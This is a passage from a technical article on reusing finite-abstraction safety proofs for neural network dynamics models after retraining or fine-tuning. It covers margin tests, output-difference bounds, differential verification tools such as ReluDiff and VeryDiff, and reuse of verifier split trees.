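# Reusing finite abstractions after a neural dynamics model is retrained or fine-tuned

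## Finite abstractions of neural dynamics models and why retraining puts them in doubt

A neural dynamics model is a neural network f that takes a system's current state, and usually a control input, and predicts the state one time step later. For a car, the state might be position and heading, and the input a steering command. Engineers train such models on recorded trajectories when they have no usable equations for the system. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the next state is the current state plus 0.1 times the output of a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each. Feeding each prediction back into the model as the current state produces a simulated trajectory.

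An engineer can use a finite abstraction to prove that the model never enters an unsafe region, which simulation cannot do because there are infinitely many starting states to try. The engineer divides the state space into finitely many cells and works out the transitions, meaning which cells the model can move to from each cell. The cells and transitions form a graph that a computer can search completely. If no path leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one, the model is safe.

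But the transitions depend on the network's weights. After retraining or fine-tuning, the saved graph describes the old network. It may still be correct for the new one, but the graph alone doesn't show whether it is.

### Building the abstraction

Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, set out the basic method for networks trained to imitate human handwriting. They started with one box around the region the model covers and repeatedly halved boxes based on where sample trajectories fell, so that areas with more samples ended up with more and smaller cells. For each cell they computed a reachable set, a region guaranteed to contain every next state the network can produce from that cell. They then filled in a table, entering a 1 in row i, column j if the reachable set of cell i touched cell j, and a 0 otherwise.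 Using networks with 20 hidden units, they needed 28 cells for one handwriting shape and 27 for another. In a follow-up, *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems*, Yang, Mo and Xiang (2024) replaced the single network with several small ones, each covering its own part of the state space, and obtained an abstraction of 11 cells.

The union of all cells to which a cell q has a transition is its successor set, S(q). An abstraction is sound if it contains every transition the network can make. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write this as an inclusion over a single step:

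f(q) ⊆ S(q) for every cell q

Here f(q) is the set of all next states from q. The cells must also cover the state space, and if the model takes a control input, the inclusion must hold for each input the controller may choose.

An abstraction that covers every single step also covers runs of any length. Suppose a run starts at a state x₀ in cell q₀. The next state f(x₀) lies in f(q₀) and therefore in S(q₀), so it lies in some cell q₁ to which q₀ has a transition. The same argument applies to q₁ and to every later cell. Every run of the network therefore stays inside some path through the graph. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) states this result for runs of every length. If no path from the starting cells reaches an unsafe cell, no run from those cells does either. A run can also leave the gridded region. *Formal Control Synthesis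 for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) handles this by treating everything outside the region as one extra cell from which there is no return.

Computed reachable sets are usually larger than the true ones, so the graph also contains spurious transitions, which the network cannot make. A path to an unsafe cell may depend on one of these, so it does not prove that the network can reach that cell. Peper and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated vehicle with known equations of motion, which had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With 216,000 cells and simple bounding boxes, each cell had 9.6 successors on average, compared with 6.7 in a graph built from sampled runs, which can miss real transitions but cannot contain spurious ones. Using the bounding-box graph, they could confirm only about 22% of the cells from which the vehicle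 does succeed.

### Bounding a network over a cell

Most of the networks at issue consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes its input through if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Take a made-up network with one state variable x between 0 and 3 and two such units:

f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Let cell A hold the states from 0 up to but not including 1, cell B the states from 1 to 2, and cell C the states above 2. Suppose C is unsafe.

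Interval arithmetic, which carries a range of values through each operation instead of a single value, is the least computationally demanding way to get a reachable set. From B, the first unit outputs something between 1 and 2 and the second something between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the network's output between 0.5 and 2.5. That range touches all three cells, including the unsafe one. Every state in B actually moves to exactly 1.5, because the two units rise together and their effects cancel, but interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as independent. In deeper networks, the resulting looseness builds up from layer to layer. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) therefore uses CROWN, a method that works backward from the output and keeps the bounds as linear functions of the input. This often makes the bounds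 much tighter with moderately more computation. CROWN would remove the looseness in this toy case, but some returns in larger networks, where many units switch between zero and positive within a single cell.

Branch and bound handles what remains by splitting the problem into cases until simple bounds settle each one. If B is cut at 1.5, interval bounds give outputs from 1 to 2 for each half, so B leads only to B. The split tree records the cuts, and here it has one cut and two leaves. A verifier, a program that proves or refutes a property for all inputs in a region, can also split on a ReLU unit, with one case where the unit is positive and another where it is zero. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe can process tens of thousands of these cases at once on a graphics processor.

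Interval bounds give outputs from 0.5 to 1.5 for cell A, so A has transitions to A and B. For C, they give outputs from 0.5 to 2.5, so C has transitions to every cell. No path from A or B reaches C, which completes the proof. Without the cut at 1.5, the proof would have failed even though the network is safe.

### Sizes and computing times

The clearest figures on how much computation it takes to abstract neural dynamics models come from Adams and colleagues. Their models include random noise, so each transition in the abstraction has a range of probabilities instead of being marked possible or impossible. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this as a standard form of abstraction for noisy systems. Some more recent work gives a sense of scale, although none of it abstracts a neural dynamics model. *DARSY* (2026) builds abstractions of noisy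 systems from sampled data. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verify an emergency braking system in which the camera model and the controller are neural networks and the vehicle dynamics are known equations.

| Work | What the cells cover | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Neural dynamics, 2 state variables, 3 layers of 20 units | 1,500 | about 65 seconds |
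| Adams and colleagues | Neural dynamics, 5 state variables, 5 layers of 100 units | 15,000 | about 2 hours |
| Peper and colleagues | Known equations, 2 state variables | 10,000 | 0.1 to 2.5 seconds |
| Peper and colleagues | Known equations, 3 state variables | 216,000 | 9 to 162 seconds |
| *DARSY* | Sampled data, temperature control | 1,002 | 1.5 to 84 seconds |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Neural camera model (grayscale) and controller | 10,000 | 1,043 GPU-hours |

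These rows are not directly comparable. The times from Adams and colleagues include the search for a controller and were measured on a laptop processor, so current verifiers running on GPUs would probably be much faster. Akinwande and colleagues follow each starting cell through up to 238 time steps instead of storing a transition table, and the network they bound includes a model that generates camera images.

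The uneven spread of computation across cells matters more for reuse. In the braking study, 2,669 of the cells took under 10 GPU-hours in total, while the cells that an earlier method had failed to resolve took about 1,030 GPU-hours. Peper and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they refined a grid by splitting cells to remove spurious transitions that had produced false alarms. The original grid of 10,000 cells took a fraction of a second, but refining it to roughly 11,500 cells took almost two hours. A method that saves work only on the easy cells would therefore save very little.

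The other limit is the number of state variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially with it. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) handle a system with 26 variables by compressing the state with a neural network and then dividing the compressed space into cells. Their dynamics model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting functions, with a neural network inside it.

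### What a finished proof leaves on disk

The partition, or list of cells, is the most durable item. It involves no claim about f, so it is valid for any network. However, *S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) adjusts cell boundaries by gradient descent to suit one particular set of dynamics, and boundaries tuned this way to the old network may suit the new one less well.

The transitions and the reachable sets used to compute them are also worth keeping. The transition table can be large, and one abstraction in *DARSY* has about 741,000 transitions for its 1,002 cells. Storing the reachable sets makes it possible to compute each cell's margin, which is the distance from its reachable set to the outside of its successor set. A cell's transitions remain valid after any update whose output change bound (a proved upper limit on how far the old and new outputs differ on that cell) is smaller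 than the margin.

The verifier may also have saved its split trees and some inner-layer sets. A template is a stored set of inner-layer values from which the property has already been proved. In the toy network, any pair of unit outputs that differ by at most 1.5 gives a next state of at most 2, which is outside the unsafe cell. If a new first layer still produces only such pairs from B, and the output layer is unchanged, the verifier doesn't need to analyze the output layer again.

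The end result is either a safety verdict or a controller. In Adams and colleagues' work, the controller finds the cell that contains the current state and picks an action based on the path through the cells so far.

### Kinds of update

"Retraining" covers several operations that do very different things to these files.

Structurally, the mildest kind of update changes only the last layer. The hidden layers stay fixed, so every bound on a hidden unit still holds, and only the final weighted sum has to be rechecked. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all layers in small steps, usually on new data. Each weight changes only a little, but changes in early layers pass through all the later ones, and together these small changes can add up to a larger change in the output.

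Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It involves no new data, and ordinary rounding moves each weight within the representable range by at most half a rounding step, so engineers know the largest possible change in advance. If the hardware also rounds the values passed between layers, the proof has to account for that as well.

A low-rank adapter freezes the old weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only these two. For a 100 by 100 weight matrix, a rank-2 adapter has 400 trainable numbers instead of 10,000. The low rank restricts the form of the change but does not bound its size, and the product can still alter every entry of the weight matrix.

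When a network is retrained from new initial weights, unit 7 in the new network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the old one, even if the two networks make almost identical predictions. A split on unit 7, or a template over the layer that contains it, no longer means anything in the new network. Cells, successor sets and cuts in the state space keep their meaning, so engineers can still test them against the new network.

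### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the old proof still works after retraining involves three separate questions: whether the old abstraction is still sound, whether engineers can repair it with little work, and whether the old safety verdict stands. The toy network shows that these questions can have different answers even when only the output layer changes.

If the constant rises from 0.5 to 0.6, every state in B moves to 1.6, which is still inside B. The other stored transitions also hold, so the old abstraction is still sound and the verdict stands. But the old split tree no longer proves this, because with a single cut at 1.5, interval bounds give outputs from 1.1 to 2.1, which reaches into C. Cutting B into quarters gives bounds of 1.35 to 1.85, which lie inside B. A recheck can therefore fail even though the abstraction is still sound, because the proof needs more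 cases.

With the constant back at 0.5 and the second unit multiplied by 1.6, the state 2 moves to 0.9, which is in A. The stored graph has no transition from B to A, so the abstraction is unsound. Adding that one transition repairs it, and there is still no path from A or B to C, so the verdict holds.

With the multiplier back at 1 and the constant at 1.1, every state in B moves to 2.1, so the abstraction is unsound and the verdict is false.

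If the graph is still sound after retraining, the verdict therefore still holds, because it was derived from the graph and the graph still contains everything the network can do. The verdict can also hold when the graph is no longer sound, so an engineer who cares only about the verdict may be able to tolerate many broken transitions. Extending the verdict from the network to the physical system also requires a bound on the model's error, of the kind that *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) certifies.

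Engineers can handle an update in several ways. They can run the verifier on the new network starting from the old split trees, since the case splits that worked for the old proof may also work for the new one. They can check whether the new network's inner-layer values still fall inside the stored templates and, if so, skip the layers after that point. Before the update, they can prove each transition for an interval network, whose weights are ranges instead of single numbers, so that any update within those ranges needs no new proof. They can find the cells where the dynamics changed and recompute only those. Or they can rebuild the abstraction from scratch, which is the simplest option and may not take long if the verifier is fast enough.

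## How much the network's output may change before a stored transition fails

A retrained network often predicts nearly the same next states as the old one, and most stored transitions still hold if the predictions change slightly. We can therefore check whether a cell's transitions remain valid by comparing how much the predictions changed with how much change the transitions tolerate. This test follows from the definitions alone.

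### The margin test

Let f be the old network and f′ the new one. For a cell q, write R(q) for the stored reachable set, S(q) for the successor set as before, and m(q) for the margin between R(q) and the outside of S(q). The output change bound D(q) guarantees that

|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ D(q) for every state x in q

For any state x in q, the old prediction f(x) lies in R(q), and the new prediction f′(x) is at most D(q) away from it. If D(q) ≤ m(q), f′(x) is still in S(q), so the old transitions of q cover every prediction the new network can make from q. If D(q) = m(q), f′(x) may land on the edge of S(q), so cells must include their edges. D(q) and m(q) must use the same distance measure, and the largest change in any one state variable is a convenient choice because cells are usually boxes. If the model takes a control input, each pair of cell and input has its own margin and bound.

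In some models, the network's output can change more than it might seem before a stored transition fails. The small model from Li and colleagues multiplies the network's output by 0.1, so a change of 0.1 in the output moves the next state by only 0.01.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same comparison to transfer a robustness proof from a pruned classifier to the original. If no output score differs by more than τ between the two networks, the proof holds for the original whenever the pruned network's top score exceeds every other score by more than 2τ, because the top score may be τ lower in the original and another score τ higher. IVAN, a verifier that starts from the old split tree, has a perturbation theorem based on a similar comparison.

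A second made-up network shows the test at work. The state x lies between 0 and 4, and cells A, B, C and D each cover one unit of it. The network is

f(x) = 0.8 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2) + 0.3

Suppose cell D is unsafe and the system starts in A. An update then raises the weight 0.8, either to 0.84 or to 0.88.

| Cell | Stored reachable set | Successors | Margin | Largest change at 0.84 | Largest change at 0.88 | True next states at 0.88 |
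|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 to 1.1 | A, B | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.3 to 1.18 |
| B | 1.1 to 1.9 | B | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.18 to 2.06 |
| C | 1.9 to 2.2 | B, C | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.06 to 2.44 |
| D | 2.2 to 2.5 | C | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 2.44 to 2.82 |

Raising the weight to 0.84 shifts the output by 0.04x. In cell B, x never exceeds 2, so the output moves by at most 0.08, which is within the cell's margin of 0.1. The other three cells also pass when each has its own bound, so the old abstraction is sound for the new network. With a single bound for the whole state space, which is 0.16, B would fail the check.

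### Enlarging the stored set when the test fails

At 0.88, cells B and D both fail the test. B's failure is real because some of its states now move into C, but D's is a false alarm because every state in D still moves to C. A pass proves that a cell's stored transitions hold, but a failure doesn't prove that they have changed.

If a cell q fails, the engineer can enlarge R(q) by D(q) on every side and find which cells the larger set touches, without bounding the new network over q from scratch. This is enough because every new prediction lies within D(q) of the stored set. The enlarged set for B is 0.94 to 2.06, which touches A, B and C. For D it is 1.88 to 2.82, which touches B and C. The result is sound, although the transitions from B to A and from D to B are spurious.

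Knowing the direction of the change removes both of them. The update raises the output by 0.08 to 0.16 in cell B and by 0.24 to 0.32 in cell D. Adding these ranges to the stored sets gives 1.18 to 2.06 and 2.44 to 2.82, which in this case are exactly the true next states. So a method that bounds the difference from both below and above is more useful than one that gives a single number.

Cell C passes the test, but its table entry is out of date because it still lists a transition to B, and no state in C moves there any longer. Such spurious transitions can accumulate in passing cells over many updates, so the graph slowly becomes less precise but remains sound.

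The update invalidated the old abstraction, but the safety verdict still holds. The system can reach B from A and can now reach C from B, but no cell, including D itself, leads to D. The engineer can confirm the verdict by searching the repaired graph again, without any further work on the network.

### How much margin a grid leaves

A margin cannot be wider than a cell, because the stored set reaches into the outermost cells of S(q). Finer grids therefore have thinner margins. In a grid with 100 cells along each of two state variables, or 10,000 cells in total, no margin exceeds 1% of a variable's range.

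More state variables also make the test harder to pass, because the stored set has two faces per variable and every face needs enough room. As a rough guide, suppose each face falls at a random position within its cell. A change of one tenth of a cell's width then leaves a given face inside with probability 0.9. About 66% of cells pass with two variables (four faces), and about 35% with five variables (ten faces). Real reachable sets aren't placed at random, but the trend should hold.

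The margin also depends on how tightly the verifier bounded the old network's outputs. In the first section's toy network, the proof with a single cut bounded cell B's outputs between 1 and 2. Those bounds fill the cell exactly, so the margin is zero and any change fails the test. Cutting B into quarters narrows the bounds to between 1.25 and 1.75 and gives a margin of 0.25. A verifier that stops as soon as it finds a proof will tend to leave small margins. Engineers who expect to retrain could have the verifier make extra splits in advance.

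They should also keep a copy of the network used to compute the stored sets and compare each new network directly with it, because adding up the changes from successive updates can overstate the difference. For example, if one update raises the weight from 0.8 to 0.84 and the next returns it to 0.8, the two changes in cell B add up to 0.16, which is over the margin, even though the final network is identical to the first.

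### Bounding the change from the weights alone

So far, the bound on the output change came from a formula with one changed weight. For a real network, following the change from layer to layer gives a bound with the least computation.

Write W and b for the weights and biases of the old network, W′ and b′ for those of the new one, and z for the values that each layer passes on. Before the ReLU, the two networks' values at layer i differ by

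W′ᵢ(z′ᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ₋₁) + (W′ᵢ − Wᵢ)zᵢ₋₁ + (b′ᵢ − bᵢ)

The first term is the difference inherited from earlier layers, and the other two are new at this layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so it can't make matters worse. Let ‖z‖ be the largest absolute entry of a vector, and let ‖W‖ be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a matrix, which is the most by which that matrix can magnify such an entry. Applying the step above to all n layers gives

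D(q) = Σᵢ ‖W′ₙ‖ ⋯ ‖W′ᵢ₊₁‖ · ( ‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ‖ · ‖zᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖b′ᵢ − bᵢ‖ )

where ‖zᵢ₋₁‖ is the largest value it takes over the cell. Houache, Aujol and Traonmilin (2025), in *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks*, prove this bound for two networks with equal biases, and the bias term follows from the same argument.

The formula suits reuse well because the layer values z come from the old network, so the verifier may already have saved bounds on them. It needs only the weights of the new network. Once the engineer has computed the norms, each cell takes only a few multiplications. Layers that did not change contribute nothing, and *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) also uses this fact in its bound for classifiers. If only the last layer changed, a single term remains, with no later layers to magnify it.

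Multiplying layer norms can greatly overestimate how much a change in an early layer affects the output. Suppose a network copies a state x between 0 and 1 into two units, then passes them through several middle layers. In each middle layer, a unit takes 1.5 times its own previous value minus 0.5 times the other unit's. Since both units start at x, they stay at x, and the output is x however many layers there are. If an update changes the two copying weights from 1 to 1.01, the output rises by at most 0.01 at any depth. But each middle layer has a norm of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the bound doubles with every layer, reaching 0.08 with three middle layers and 10.24 with ten. The bound is loose because it also covers changes that move the two units in opposite directions, while this update always moves them together.

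Houache and colleagues compared a bound of this kind with the real output error in image classifiers with rounded weights. For ResNet18, which has 18 layers, the bound was about 10³², while the real error was at most about 10³. For MobileNetV2, with 53 layers, the bound was about 10⁵³. They used a simplified version of the sum above, which is looser than the sum itself, and their networks are far deeper than the dynamics models that Adams and colleagues abstracted, which have three to five hidden layers. For models that shallow, the bound may be usable for small updates, though margins of 1% of the range leave little room for even a tenfold overestimate.

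A second weakness, unrelated to depth, is that the layer-by-layer bound depends on which weight changes, even when the effect on the output is the same. In the four-cell network, multiplying the input of the first ReLU by 1.05 has the same effect as raising the outer weight from 0.8 to 0.84. The bound for cell B is 0.08 if the outer weight changes, but 1.3 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.13 if the inner weight changes, in which case B fails.

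Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) remove this dependence in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. They multiply the weights along each path from an input or a bias to the output, then add up how much these products change. In the example, one product goes from 0.8 to 0.84 whichever of the two weights moved. Multiplying the total change of 0.04 by the largest input value in B gives a bound of 0.08. For cells where the input stays below 1, the multiplier is 1. They also prove that the path bound is never looser than an earlier bound built from layer norms.

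Their theorem requires that no weight changes sign. The sum over paths is also easy to compute only in certain cases, such as when all weights move toward zero, as in pruning. It then takes two passes through the network, and Gonon and colleagues timed the underlying calculation at 15 milliseconds for ResNet18. Fine-tuning moves weights both toward and away from zero, but an engineer can compare the old and new networks with a third. Each of its weights is whichever of the old and new weights is closer to zero, or zero if the sign changed. Both comparisons meet the conditions, and adding their bounds gives a bound on the difference between the old and new networks' outputs.

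But a sum over all paths also includes paths that are switched off in a given cell. If the weight −0.5 in the four-cell network changes to −0.4, the output doesn't change in A or B, because the second ReLU outputs zero there. But the path bound for B is 0.6, and the layer-by-layer bound is 0.2. A tighter bound has to account for how the units behave in each cell.

### Bounding the difference of two networks directly

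Bounding the two networks separately over a cell and subtracting the ranges gives too wide a range for the change in output, even when both bounds are exact, because the subtraction allows the networks to receive different inputs. With the weight at 0.84, the new network sends cell B to between 1.14 and 1.98, while the old network sent it to between 1.1 and 1.9. Subtracting these ranges puts the change between −0.76 and 0.88, but for any single input in the cell it is between 0.04 and 0.08.

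Differential verification avoids this by analyzing both networks together and bounding the difference at every unit. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced it for ReLU networks. Like the layer-by-layer bound, the tool splits the difference into an inherited part and a new part, but it keeps a signed range for each unit, while the norm formula keeps one number for a whole layer. At each ReLU it distinguishes nine cases, depending on whether the unit is always on, always off or undecided in each network. The difference is zero if the unit is off in both networks and passes through unchanged if it is on in both. If the unit is undecided in both but the new input exceeds the old one by between 0 and d, the new output also exceeds the old one by between 0 and d, however large the values are. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the input region along the variable that most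 affects the difference.

In one check, which compared a network with itself, ReluDiff proved in under a second that the difference was below any chosen bound, however small. ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, timed out after several hours on a merged copy of the pair, and DeepPoly, another such verifier, could not prove it however long it ran. The main experiments used 49 networks whose weights had been cut from 32 to 16 bits: 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance controllers, three classifiers of handwritten digits and one classifier of human activities. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and neither of the other tools proved more than 413.

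When ReluDiff reaches an undecided unit, it often replaces a formula with a constant range, which loses information. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen et al., 2020) keeps linear formulas instead. It also gives some undecided units their own symbols, so that errors from the same unit can partly cancel later. The paper shows the effect on a small network with two hidden layers, two inputs between −2 and 2, and weights rounded to whole numbers.

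| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Linear formulas at undecided units | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Linear formulas and extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The improvement was similar on a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 units. When every pixel could vary by 3 gray levels, a single pass gave an average bound of 0.20 on the difference, compared with 0.59 for an upgraded ReluDiff. At 8 gray levels, the average bounds were 1.30 and 3.80. Larger input regions give looser bounds, so small cells help here even though they make margins thinner.

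The ACAS Xu controllers, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, are the closest of these networks in size to a typical dynamics model. For one property across all 45 controllers, Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff needed 523 seconds to prove an output difference below 0.05. For a difference below 0.01, it needed 11,400 seconds and left four controllers unresolved. The output scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a grid with 100 cells per variable would have cells 0.01 wide, and even the stricter proof would not pass the margin test. But many of the other properties took only seconds, and the processors and methods of 2020 are now out of date.

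Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, brought a more precise way of describing sets to the problem. Their tool, VeryDiff, uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a center plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1, so two values that depend on the same noise term rise and fall together. VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for their difference. A linear layer changes the difference zonotope Z^Δ by the rule

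new Z^Δ = W₁Z^Δ + (W₁ − W₂)Z″ + (b₁ − b₂)

where Z″ describes the second network's values. This step is exact. If the networks are identical, every term is zero and stays zero. Of the nine ReLU cases, only three force VeryDiff to add a new noise term to the difference for the approximation error.

Many of the tested updates went beyond rounding by pruning the networks and, in some cases, training them further. The reported results mostly cover how many properties each tool could prove and how fast.

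| Networks | Other tool | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by other tool | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| Digit classifiers | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Digit classifiers | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

α,β-CROWN is a leading verifier for single networks, and Teuber and colleagues caution that the 517-fold speedup may be exaggerated because of how it spent its time on those classifiers. The clearest evidence for the method comes from switching off the difference zonotope within VeryDiff itself. With it on, the tool certified about 15 times as many of the digit-classifier properties. They also warn that the advantage may shrink as the weights move further apart.

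These methods need two networks with the same number of layers, and they improve on plain subtraction only if corresponding units behave alike. Units usually still behave alike after fine-tuning, pruning or rounding. After retraining from new initial weights, W₁ − W₂ is about as large as the weights themselves, so the methods are unlikely to do much better than plain subtraction.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between a network and a copy whose activation functions are replaced with polynomials. The method handles convolutional layers and smooth activations such as GELU as well as ReLU, so engineers could use it on dynamics models that aren't built from ReLU units. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares two different inputs to one network. Its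 method handles classifiers with six layers of 50 units or a single layer of 500, while earlier tools for the same property handled at most 15 units. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also compares two runs of one network, and applies branch and bound to the differences between paired units. If this works as well for two networks, it could tighten the bounds on cells where a single pass isn't enough.

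ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff all bound the new network over the cell as part of their work, so using them to repair an abstraction doesn't avoid that analysis. If one quick pass produced the stored reachable set, another quick pass over the new network will do just as well, and bounding the difference adds nothing. Bounding the difference helps in cells where the old verifier needed thousands of splits to get a tight set. There, the stored set plus a small difference can be much tighter than the result of one pass over the new network. These cells may matter most, because a minority of hard cells can take most of the computing time.

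Teuber and colleagues explain that even a tight bound on the difference at each input may give a loose bound on the new outputs, because adding the set of differences to the stored set ignores which input produced which value. For example, if the weight in the four-cell network falls from 0.8 to 0.76, the output in cell B drops by between 0.04 and 0.08. Applying that drop to the stored set gives 1.02 to 1.86, while the true range is 1.06 to 1.82. The engineer can intersect the enlarged set with the new network's own bounds from the same run, because both are sound.

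All of these experiments used classifiers or controllers, and most tested whether a difference stays below a fixed tolerance. None measured how many cells of a fine-tuned dynamics model would pass the margin test. To get bounds for future updates, an engineer can replace the second network with an interval network, though the results are looser.

### Transitions with probability intervals

The margin test does not work for the noisy models that Adams and colleagues abstract, whose transitions have ranges of probabilities. Even a small change in the prediction changes these probabilities, so there is no margin to absorb it.

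Suppose the four-cell system adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the network's output. From cell B, the old network predicts at most 1.9, and at that value the noise carries the state past 2 into C with probability 0.31. The stored interval for the transition is therefore 0 to 0.31. After the update to 0.84, the prediction can be as high as 1.98, which raises the maximum probability to 0.46, above the stored limit, even though B passed the margin test for the same update without noise.

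The enlargement rule still works. The engineer enlarges the stored reachable set by D(q) and recomputes the lowest and highest probabilities over the larger set. This requires only the formula for the noise, with no further analysis of the network. In the example, it gives the correct upper limit of 0.46. But the engineer must repeat this for every cell in which the network changed.

A rougher correction avoids even that. If the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, moving its center by a distance D changes the probability of landing in any given region by at most about 0.4 × D/σ. The engineer can extend every interval by this amount at both ends, keeping the limits between 0 and 1. For cell B, with D = 0.08, the correction is 0.16, which raises the upper limit from 0.31 to 0.47.

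If only the final guarantee matters, the stored intervals can stay as they are. If the old analysis proved that the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least p, and the controller is unchanged, then the new system stays safe for N steps with probability at least p − N × 0.4 × D/σ, where D is now the largest change over all cells. With D = 0.001, σ = 0.2 and ten steps, a guarantee of 0.95 becomes 0.93. The subtracted term grows with N, so this method is useless for a guarantee over an unlimited number of steps, and the engineer has to correct the intervals and analyze the graph again.

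## Rechecking the old case splits on the new network

When a cell fails the margin test, the verifier has to bound the new network over that cell. This can take thousands of splits in a hard cell, but the split tree from the old run can shorten the work. The verifier chooses splits by heuristic because it can't determine in advance which ones will tighten its bounds enough, and the tree records how well those choices worked.

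If fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly, most units that switched between zero and positive within the cell will still do so. The bounds are then loose in the same places, and the same splits tighten them. So the verifier can compute bounds for the new network only at the leaves of the old tree. If every leaf passes, the cell's old transitions hold. The engineer doesn't need an output change bound for this, and using old splits that suit the new network badly only wastes time.

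### Why the old tree cannot produce a false proof

Every split divides a case into two smaller cases that together cover it. A cut at 1.5 separates the states below 1.5 from those at 1.5 and above. A split on a ReLU unit separates the states that give the unit a negative input from those that don't, and the two sides cover every state whatever the weights are. Every state in the cell therefore still belongs to exactly one leaf of the old tree under the new network. If the verifier proves the property for the new network at every leaf, it has proved it for every state in the cell.

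Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) prove this by induction on the number of splits in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, and their tool, IVAN, relies on it. The tree can come from any network with the same architecture, as long as the bounds at the leaves are computed for the new network.

If a leaf fails, the verifier splits it further, as it would in a fresh run. In the first section's toy network, raising the constant to 0.6 meant the proof for cell B needed quarters instead of halves. A fresh run would take seven bound computations: one for the whole cell, two for the halves and four for the quarters. Starting from the old leaves takes six, because it skips the whole cell.

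Even when every leaf passes, reusing the tree saves just under half of the bound computations, because a tree with L leaves has L − 1 internal nodes and the verifier skips only those. Ugare and colleagues derive the same limit for small last-layer changes, assuming that a fresh run would build the same tree and that every bound takes equally long. The verifier can save more only by making the tree smaller.

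An abstraction needs several such proofs for each cell. In a regular grid with box-shaped reachable sets, a successor set is also a box, so the verifier has to prove an upper and a lower limit for each state variable. IVAN handles one inequality at a time, so a model with three state variables would have up to six trees per cell, or six for each pair of cell and control input.

### Reordering and pruning the splits

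IVAN makes the tree smaller by measuring how well each split worked on the old network. Ugare and colleagues give an example of reuse with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLU units, r₁ to r₄. The verifier must prove that the output plus 14 is never negative. Its first lower bound on that sum is −7, which is too low to prove the property, so it splits on r₁ and continues until the tree has four splits and five leaves. For a second network with slightly different weights, a fresh run builds the same tree and computes nine bounds, while reusing the tree requires five, one per leaf.

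To score a split on unit r at node n, IVAN compares the lower bound LB before and after the split:

I(n, r) = min( LB(n₁) − LB(n), LB(n₂) − LB(n) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the two new cases. The formula takes the smaller improvement because the verifier has to settle both of them. Averaging the score over every node where the verifier split on r gives an observed score, H_obs(r). IVAN then combines this with H, the score that the verifier would normally use to choose a split:

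new score = α · H + (1 − α) · (H_obs − θ)

The number α sets the weight of the usual score, and a split counts as poor if its improvement is below θ. In the example, r₁ drops from first place to last. A fresh run with the new ranking computes five bounds and makes two splits, and plain reuse also computes five bounds.

Plain reuse keeps the old tree's poor splits, and a fresh run with better rankings discards the good ones too. IVAN combines the two approaches by pruning the old tree. Working down from the root, it removes each split whose improvement was no more than θ. Each removal leaves two subtrees for one node, and IVAN keeps the one from the case whose bound was closer to the parent's. That case was more like the parent problem, so its later splits are more likely to suit the parent. In the example, IVAN removes the split on r₁ and one of the subtrees below it, which leaves three leaves.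 All three pass on the new network, so the proof takes three bounds instead of nine.

The pruned tree still covers the whole problem, so a proof that uses it is sound. But its leaves are larger cases than the original ones, and the verifier has not proved them even for the old network. If IVAN prunes too much, the verifier has to put some of the splits back.

### How far the last layer can change

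Ugare and colleagues also work out how far the weights of the last layer can move before the old tree stops working. They write the property as CᵀY ≥ 0, where Y is the vector of outputs and C selects the combination of outputs that must not become negative. The update adds a matrix E to the last layer's weights and changes nothing else. If the size of E is at most δ, and

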